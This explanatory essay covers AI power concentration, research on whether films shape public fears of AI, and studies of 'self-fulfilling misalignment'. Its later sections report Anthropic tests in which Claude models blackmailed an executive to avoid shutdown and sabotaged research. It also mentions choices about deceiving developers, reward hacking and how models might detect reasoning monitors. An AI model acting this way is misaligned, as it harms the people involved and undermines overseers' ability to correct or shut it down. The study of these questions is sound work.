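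One reason to expect many centres of power is that the competitors are close. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, a score of 55. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and that leading models from OpenAI and Google had 53. Moonshot also promised to release the model's weights, so that anyone could download and run it. A company cannot easily dominate the world with abilities that its rivals sell and anyone can download. States compete too, and a government that sees another pulling ahead has reason to spend more or to steal the leader's weights.

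How far open-weight models lag depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Small gaps can reopen quickly. By 4 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

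So there are several centres of AI development at the end of 2026. But these comparisons cover only released models, and companies have better ones in-house. Downloading a model's weights also doesn't provide the computing power to run a million copies of it.

A short lead today could still become a decisive one later. Suppose AI research becomes ten times faster once models can do most of it, and the leader reaches that point 93 days before anyone else. In those 93 days, the leader would make 930 days' worth of progress at the old pace, or about two and a half years. According to METR, Anthropic's July models may already have passed the company's warning threshold for such a speed-up. If it is possible, the number of centres could fall quickly, and today's close race is only weak evidence that it won't.

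### Opposite remedies

People who fear an uncontrolled machine tend to want few AI projects and a strong authority that can inspect them and shut them down, but concentrating power this way increases the danger of absorption into a collective. People who fear absorption want power dispersed so that anyone can refuse to join, which makes an uncontrolled machine harder to prevent.

A simple calculation supports the first group. If each of *n* projects independently has a chance *p* of producing a dangerously misaligned system, the chance that at least one does so is

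1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 5%, the chance of at least one failure is 5% for one project and about 40% for ten. But if the only project fails, nobody else has a comparable system to resist with. Which risk matters more depends on whether one bad system among ten could do irreversible harm before the other nine stopped it. The tests of shared errors found that faults are correlated between models, which makes it less likely that at least one of the ten fails but more likely that they all fail together.

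Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) applies these considerations to a proposal to merge Western AGI development into one project closely tied to the US government. A merger would end racing between Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to get ahead. But regulation could also restrain them, and competition sometimes improves safety because companies have reason to expose one another's failures. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooled computing power could give the United States a longer lead and more time to be careful, but it could also prompt China to pool its own. A single project might have better security, but it would also be a more tempting target for spies.

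The clearest drawback of a single centralised project is that it would concentrate power. With no competitor, the project would have little reason to sell its best systems to anyone else, and fewer outside experts could discover a secret loyalty in them. The designers could add checks and balances, but leaders could reverse these policies, whereas competing companies limit one another whether they want to or not. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good, but its firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident either way. Its later note on world government is compatible with this, since it argues only that it would be better for a project likely to end up ruling the world to answer to several democracies than to one government or company.

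The opposite remedy, publishing a model's weights, is disputed. It lets researchers examine the model and lets people use it without a company's permission, so nobody can cut them off. It also gives the model to criminals, who can remove its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that the model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws first, but they also have to get the fix onto everyone's computer. OpenAI could quarantine its internal model after the July attack, but no developer can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

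Releasing a model's weights openly also disperses control less than it appears to. A million people who download the same model can each choose how to use it, but they are all still using one model, and its popularity may reduce demand for other models that could catch its mistakes.

Neither remedy suits gradual disempowerment. Strong central oversight gives more power to a state that may be losing its reasons to serve people, while dispersal strengthens the competition that pushes people out of work and decision-making. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI systems make, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They acknowledge that limits on AI would mostly delay the problem. Every limit costs money, so companies will look for ways around it, and if only some countries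 adopt them, the countries whose people have the least say may end up with the strongest economies.

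## Do stories about AI takeover change public opinion?

Voters' fears will partly determine whether governments concentrate or disperse AI development, and people who dislike *The Terminator* often blame the film for those fears. Their complaint combines two separate claims, that people know AI from films and that films change what they believe about it. Critics of AI safety campaigns often make a third, independent claim, that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

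### How people know about AI

Films are one place where people learn about AI. In July 2019, Google and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that 40% had learned about AI from movies or TV shows, nearly as many as from social media (45%) or television reports (42%). It also cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Just 13% of the Google and Ipsos respondents had learned about AI by using it. That share must be much higher now, since YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported in October 2026 that half of Britons use AI every week.

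Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study ideas about AI at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted the main themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope AI will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then stop needing one another. They hope AI will give them power over others but fear it will turn on them. Each hope becomes the matching fear when people lose control of the AI. Skynet belongs to the last pair, because the Americans in the story build it to defend themselves and then lose control of it.

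Cave and Dihal then worked with Kate Coughlan of the BBC to test these ideas on the British public. *Scary Robots* (2019) describes their survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. Everyone who had heard of AI read one sentence about each hope and each fear.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
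| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Please us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The idea behind Skynet was therefore well known in Britain before ChatGPT existed. 16% of people thought it unlikely, and about twice as many thought it likely. The sentence closest to the Borg, about becoming more machine than human, was the least familiar of the eight. It describes a drone's body but leaves out the shared mind, so the survey is only a rough guide to how many people worry about being absorbed into one.

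Where people got these ideas is less clear. Cave and colleagues asked whether respondents had heard them in the media or in conversation, which covers news as well as films. When 622 people described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. Many of the others may have been thinking of a film robot without saying so. Poorer respondents were less likely than richer ones to have heard the idea of an uprising (39% against 47%). Cave and colleagues had expected them to know it well, because British tabloids often put a picture of the Terminator above even harmless AI news. The researchers recommended further research into which stories had given people their views.

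### Do films change what viewers believe?

Surveys comparing heavy and light viewers of science fiction have had mixed results. Devoted fans were more opposed to autonomous weapons in Young and Carpenter's survey. But Matthew Nisbet and Robert Goidel (2007) found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of therapeutic cloning, and Paul Brewer and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern for AI. David Kirby, who studies science in the cinema, suggests that even a frightening film can excite people about a technology by showing it working, even if the plot ends badly. His examples include *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film that contributed to the development of virtual reality.

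None of these surveys shows that the viewing came before the opinions. Comparing countries doesn't settle whether the stories change opinion either. When Kelley and colleagues asked what feelings AI brought to mind, about three in ten people in the United States, Canada, Australia and France expressed worry, but only 14% did in South Korea and 9% in India. Hollywood films reach all six countries, so exposure to them is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the countries also differ in wealth, local media and how people answer surveys.

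To show that a film causes a change, researchers have to decide at random who watches it. Appel, Krause and colleagues did this with 56 students in *Meaning Through Fiction*. 29 students watched *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief makes friends with the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which is about a supposed time machine and has no robots. Afterwards the students answered questions about robots that care for old people, and they answered them again about two weeks later.

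The robot film clearly changed one thing. On a five-point scale, it raised students' sense that they understood what such robots were for by a full point, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. Appel and colleagues then traced a path from understanding to acceptance. Each extra point of understanding went with 0.38 points more agreement that the robots fitted the student's own principles, and each point of that agreement went with 0.79 points more willingness to use one. Multiplying the three steps gives the film's indirect effect:

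1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30.

This is the basis for saying that the film made viewers more open to robots, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The two groups' willingness differed by only 0.16 points overall, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the film may have had no effect on willingness. If one path adds 0.30 and the total is 0.16, other influences must have reduced willingness. Appel and colleagues suggest that some people may like a robot less once they understand it better. Random assignment also supports a causal claim only for the first step. The other two steps are correlations among the students, and someone who already approved of care robots would score high on both principles and willingness whichever film they saw.

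*Robot & Frank* is also a friendly film, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story about a dangerous invention might produce more negative results. If their account is right, *The Terminator* should also leave viewers with a clear idea of what an AI is, though a misleading one. Some related evidence suggests that people take information from stories they know are invented. In experiments by Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues (2003), readers used information from short stories, some of it wrong, to answer general-knowledge questions. David Rapp and colleagues (2014) found that this also happens with fantastical stories, though less often than with realistic ones. So viewers probably discount science fiction only partly.

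Fiction may have a larger effect on what people consider justified. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian stories such as *The Hunger Games*. The stories consistently made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Jones and Paris found no evidence for the more common worry that such stories make people trust government less or feel politically powerless.

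These experiments are stronger evidence of causation than any survey of viewing habits, but they concern dystopias in general rather than AI. Saying that violence can be justified is also very different from committing it. Researchers of AI stories usually ask whether *The Terminator* makes people afraid of AI, but they have neglected a question these experiments suggest, which is whether such stories make people more tolerant of sabotage. *Terminator 2* shows sympathetic characters blowing up a company's laboratory to save the world, and a viewer could come away more accepting of such acts but no more worried about AI.

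### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, also mentions a similarly dismissive *Washington Post* article from the following week. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* traced the dominant stories about AI to Hollywood and science fiction, and thought that stories of superintelligence might distract people from more pressing problems.

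*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two steps. The first is that such talk has effects like more hype and investment, and the second is that those effects hinder work on present harms. Either step can fail. Investment and talk of extinction did rise together, but ChatGPT could have caused both. Even if the talk did increase investment, that wouldn't mean anyone gave less attention to biased software. The argument looks stronger when applied to technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, because that could distract from present harms.

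People might worry less about AI bias or job losses after reading that AI could cause human extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

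In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about its immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in content rather than tone. Depending on the experiment, people then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

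The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But people in every group still thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. If anything, the extinction headlines also slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment. The control group had read nothing about AI, so this small rise may come from thinking about AI at all rather than about extinction.

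In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. In the third experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check such findings, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so this result is consistent with a fall of about 0.2 points but not one of 0.42. Any distraction from immediate harms is therefore small at most. Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, concluding that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

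Reading five headlines is very different from watching a film. Headlines are presented as true, which gives readers more reason to argue with them than viewers have to argue with *The Terminator*. The film also holds viewers' attention for nearly two hours with characters they care about. Most participants had presumably known such stories for years, as in the killer-robot survey, so the experiments measure only the effect of a few more warnings.

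The results also provide little evidence about institutions. A survey respondent can give both extinction and bias the highest rating, but legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human, notes that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues think influential policy agendas neglect documented harms. The review treats Hoes and Gilardi's finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves the question open for funding, expertise and regulation. Settling it would require a study of what governments and funders did, such as whether money for work on discrimination fell as money for work on catastrophe rose.

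### Which warnings move people to act

Some people who take the danger of extinction seriously have a different complaint, that warning about it doesn't work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want the public to press governments for rules on AI. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but they think such warnings don't work on most of the public.

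Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people don't take the danger of an AI takeover seriously. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of very rapid progress feels unrealistic. And they respond best to things they can connect with their own lives, which is hard when nothing like an AI takeover has happened. Films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* partly make up for this by giving people something to imagine, but Trippenbach and colleagues think the heroes and killer robots make the danger seem like a matter for superheroes rather than for policy.

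*The Day After*, the nuclear war film that depressed Reagan, fits this theory poorly because it dealt with mass death and still affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that in 1983 people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombing of their own cities. That is plausible, but it implies that a film about catastrophe can mobilise people if they connect it to real experience. AI incidents might eventually provide that experience.

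An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, weapons of mass destruction, then mental health and inequality. Messages about extinction came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

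This method forces people to choose, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not. But it measures only how strong each message is compared with the others. The message in last place might still persuade many people if they saw it alone, and three sentences on a theme are a small sample of what a campaigner could write. One poorly received message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The test also didn't measure whether anybody signed a petition or called a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people who worry about their jobs rarely connect the worry with politics, and often think it is up to them to retrain. So people may agree with even the winning theme more readily than they act on it.

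Data on internet searches provide better evidence of behaviour. Americans and others hardly ever searched for "AI regulation", even after the widely reported extinction statement of 2023. Searches rose in late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. The timing suggests that real events prompted people to search for regulation when years of warnings had not, though a search is a very small political act.

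### Polls since July 2026

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans surveyed were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a similar result from another poll two weeks earlier. According to TechSpot's *Pew survey*, 52% of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported in September that concern has grown in Britain.

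These polls cannot show whether the Hugging Face attack itself frightened people or reminded them of Skynet. The respondents had seen the old films, read about rogue agents, and just heard new warnings from the industry, and the pollsters had no randomly assigned comparison group that had missed the news. Quinnipiac's figures do not show a general shift in opinion either, since 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

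Trends over several years are more informative. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares American opinion in 2023 and September 2026. Concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. *The Terminator* is a poor explanation for this difference, because the film did not change and conservatives have presumably seen it about as often as liberals. Party politics is a better one, because a Republican president has made faster AI development his policy. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious.

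Films could still affect how people interpret an event. Someone who knows the Skynet story may read about a swarm of AI agents and see a machine rebellion, while someone who doesn't may see a security failure. To measure this, researchers would have to question the same people before and after an incident, or show a film to a random half of a group and then give the whole group the same news report.

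Polls show that Americans' fears are not simply copied from film and television. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents. Unlike Sarah Connor, most people don't want to destroy the technology. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans would rather slow its development than stop it, and that they are worried about their jobs.

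## AI models trained on stories about hostile AI

Stories about hostile AI may affect AI systems as well as people. Language models learn from internet text, which includes many plot summaries of *The Terminator* and arguments about Skynet. If models learn from such stories how an AI is supposed to behave, the film could help bring about what it depicts, even though it is not evidence that AI will turn on its makers.

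In March 2025, Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner set out the idea that training AI models on stories about hostile AI could make them hostile, and called it "self-fulfilling misalignment". Turner urged AI companies to test for the effect, but calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

The proposed mechanism begins in pretraining. A passage might say that an AI has just discovered its operators' plan to switch it off. Predicting the next lines well depends on what AIs usually do in such passages, and in many of them the AI fights back. Developers later train the model to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. Because the assistant is also an AI, the model may apply to it what it learned about AIs in general.

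A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how later training could hide the problem. Suppose that in a given situation the model acts as a treacherous computer with probability *w*, and otherwise as a loyal assistant. If the treacherous computer misbehaves 90% of the time and the loyal assistant 2%, the overall rate is

0.9*w* + 0.02(1 − *w*).

The model misbehaves about 28% of the time when *w* is 0.3, and about 3% of the time when safety training lowers *w* to 0.01. But safety training may lower *w* only in the kinds of situation it covers. *w* could still be high in an unfamiliar situation that reads like the start of a thriller.

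### Changing what models read about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of this idea. They trained small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text with most documents about AI removed, roughly 9% of the total. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of their training. One model's documents showed AI systems facing dangerous choices and misbehaving, while the other's showed them behaving well. Other AI models wrote these documents in the style of research papers, news reports, textbooks, science fiction and film summaries.

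The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles, interviews and essays about AI safety, and the invented documents described similar situations. They based the other 1,503 on a textbook and wrote no documents to match them, so these questions are a better test of whether a model has learned something general.

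The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. The last column gives the results after post-training, in which the researchers trained every model on the same conversations and examples of preferred answers.

| Text about AI in training | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
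| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned examples added only near the end | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The aligned examples made by far the largest difference, and the improvement carried over to the textbook questions. Misaligned examples throughout training raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51% on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook ones. Even that increase is doubtful, because both rates are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers could also afford to train only one model on each mixture. Their margins of error reflect different wordings of the questions, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training.

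The stronger evidence that bad examples do harm comes from the model that was given them only in roughly the last tenth of its training. It chose the misaligned answer well over half the time on both sets of questions, too often to be guessing.

Surprisingly, after post-training, the model that had read misaligned examples throughout did better than the one trained on ordinary text, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that sees plenty of bad behaviour early may represent it more distinctly, which makes it easier for later training to suppress. The model that saw the examples late remained worse than the ordinary one, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why the timing matters.

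These questions measure what a model picks from a list, which may differ from what an agent would do in the middle of a long task. Further training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice also made all four main models broadly misaligned, including the one trained earlier on text about well-behaved AI.

### The blackmail test

The idea became widely known because of a test that Anthropic gave to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In the test, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude monitors email at a fictional company and learns that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, earlier models resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, which was the rate for Opus 4.

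The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few alternatives, saying they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" (Fortune, 2025). The 96% is therefore weak evidence of how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Models from other companies also misbehaved in these tests. Learning from much the same web text could explain this, but so could the lack of alternatives.

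*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical version of Anthropic's account, considers three explanations for this behaviour. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, training for other skills might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

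Anthropic concluded that gaps in safety training were mostly responsible for the misbehaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, but in the blackmail test Claude was an agent using software tools. When Anthropic gave a smaller model a scaled-down version of that training, misbehaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude, so using a different name weakened its effect.

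Anthropic then tried to change its models' predictions about how an AI would behave. It trained them on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have, and on invented stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Although the stories were not about blackmail, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 of the stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

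The Anthropic experiment by Kutasov and colleagues is the closest thing to a replication of the finding that good examples help, and it used much more capable models. But the two teams got different results with fiction. Tice and colleagues also tried adding a friendly AI to out-of-copyright novels, giving Huckleberry Finn an AI companion, for example. This worked far less well than their documents about high-stakes choices. They suspect that too much of each novel is plot and scenery, and that small models cannot apply a lesson from a river journey to a question about deceiving developers. Anthropic's stories included the AI's reasons for its decisions, which may have made the lesson clearer. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories mattered, and think that any stories about kind, ethical AI might have been enough.

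Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5's score is less impressive because the company had trained it on scenarios that closely resembled the test. The same kind of training brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. Later models' training data may also have included descriptions of the test, since Anthropic published it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models from several companies still misbehaved in other simulated settings.

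### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

In May 2026, Leistner (2026) reported in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* that the company thought fictional stories online were the reason. Ars Technica ran a similar headline that month, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

Anthropic encouraged this reading. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI through science fiction, but this was a guess that none of their experiments tested. Ars Technica also quotes a broader description from the company, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That covers news reports, forum arguments and safety research as well as novels and films.

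The success of the good stories doesn't settle whether stories about hostile AI cause bad behaviour. Good stories could improve a model's behaviour whatever had made it bad, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. An AI given a goal also has some reason to resist shutdown, whatever it has read.

In another remedy, which involved no stories about AI, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Across three tests, including the blackmail one, this cut the average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%. Training on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations like the tests cut the rate only to 15%. When those examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Claude 4's problem may therefore have had less to do with the villains in its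 training data than with how little it had learned about why an agent should refuse to misbehave.

Tice and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction either. Their filter removed every document that mentioned Skynet or HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also removed documents that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, and those that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". The fall from 45% to 31% could have come from losing any of this material. Researchers could separate the effects by training one model without AI fiction, another without AI news and a third without safety research. Neither team did this, though training one of these small models costs only about $35,000.

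Models may also learn hostile behavior from stories about human villains. Blackmail, for example, is a familiar crime in fiction about people. *Story Imprinting* (2026), from the research group Truthful AI, found that a model can pick up habits from human characters. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of the stories, someone insults a helpful adviser, who stays friendly but starts slipping in harmful suggestions. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories in the training data, the rate with rude users was below 1%.

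In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters did not have significantly more influence than stories about people. An earlier study by Roger Grosse and colleagues (2023) is consistent with this. They looked for the training documents that had most influenced a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down, and one of them was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

How closely a character resembled the assistant did matter. The researchers gave helpful and dismissive characters different quirks, such as talking about bees or crows when told not to do something. The model adopted the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. If this holds for villains, Skynet should be a fairly weak influence, because it never helps anyone. HAL is polite and useful until it starts killing the crew, so it would be a worse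 example for a model to learn from.

In these experiments, researchers trained models on concentrated sets of stories after ordinary pretraining. In one set of tests, the stories had substantially less influence when the researchers mixed them with text like that used in pretraining. The experiments therefore show that stories can change a model, but not how much the stories already on the internet have affected models.

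### Should people write less about AI risk?

If training on text about misaligned AI makes models less aligned, people who warn about misalignment may be contributing to the danger. Critics have made this complaint about the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a possible AI takeover. Tice and colleagues based some of their test questions on that scenario.

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project, accepts that training on text about misaligned AI can make a model misaligned, but argues that this takes unusual conditions. The text has to be extremely prominent in training, with little later training to counteract it. The paper cites an experiment on reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) in which every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced the cheating.

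Opus 4's behavior is a reason to be less confident that post-training will protect a model. Opus 4 had gone through a leading company's full post-training and still resorted to blackmail, because that training had hardly covered agents with tools. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, post-training protects a model only in situations similar to the ones it covers, and developers cannot anticipate every situation.

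Still, one writer who avoided the subject would change almost nothing. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of misaligned examples. A 5,000-word essay has roughly 7,000 tokens, so they used the equivalent of nearly 800,000 essays, which raised the share of misaligned answers by six points on one set of questions. A famous text copied on thousands of websites would have more effect than a single essay. But commercial models train on far more text than these small ones did, which dilutes any single essay further.

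Adding good examples to the training data would probably help more than getting everyone to stop writing about AI risk. Removing most text about AI lowered the rate on the article questions from 45% to 31%, while adding aligned examples to unfiltered text lowered it to 9%. Doing both lowered it to 4%, but after post-training, the model with both treatments scored 16% and the one with only the added examples scored 13%.

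Examples of good AI behavior often depend on discussion of the risk. In many of them, an AI considers deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown and then decides against it. A model trained without text about these choices may be poorly prepared to make them. People also need to read about the danger to study it or make rules about it.

Developers can do much more about this than writers can, because they choose the training text. They also don't have to retrain a model from scratch. When Tice and colleagues added examples of AI behaving well in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, the share of cases in which the model chose the misaligned option fell to 1%, and it was 15% after post-training. General ability fell slightly, by about two percentage points on average across seven standard tests.

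The case for keeping some technical details out of training is stronger. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect this monitoring. Developers can filter out those documents, so researchers can keep publishing them.
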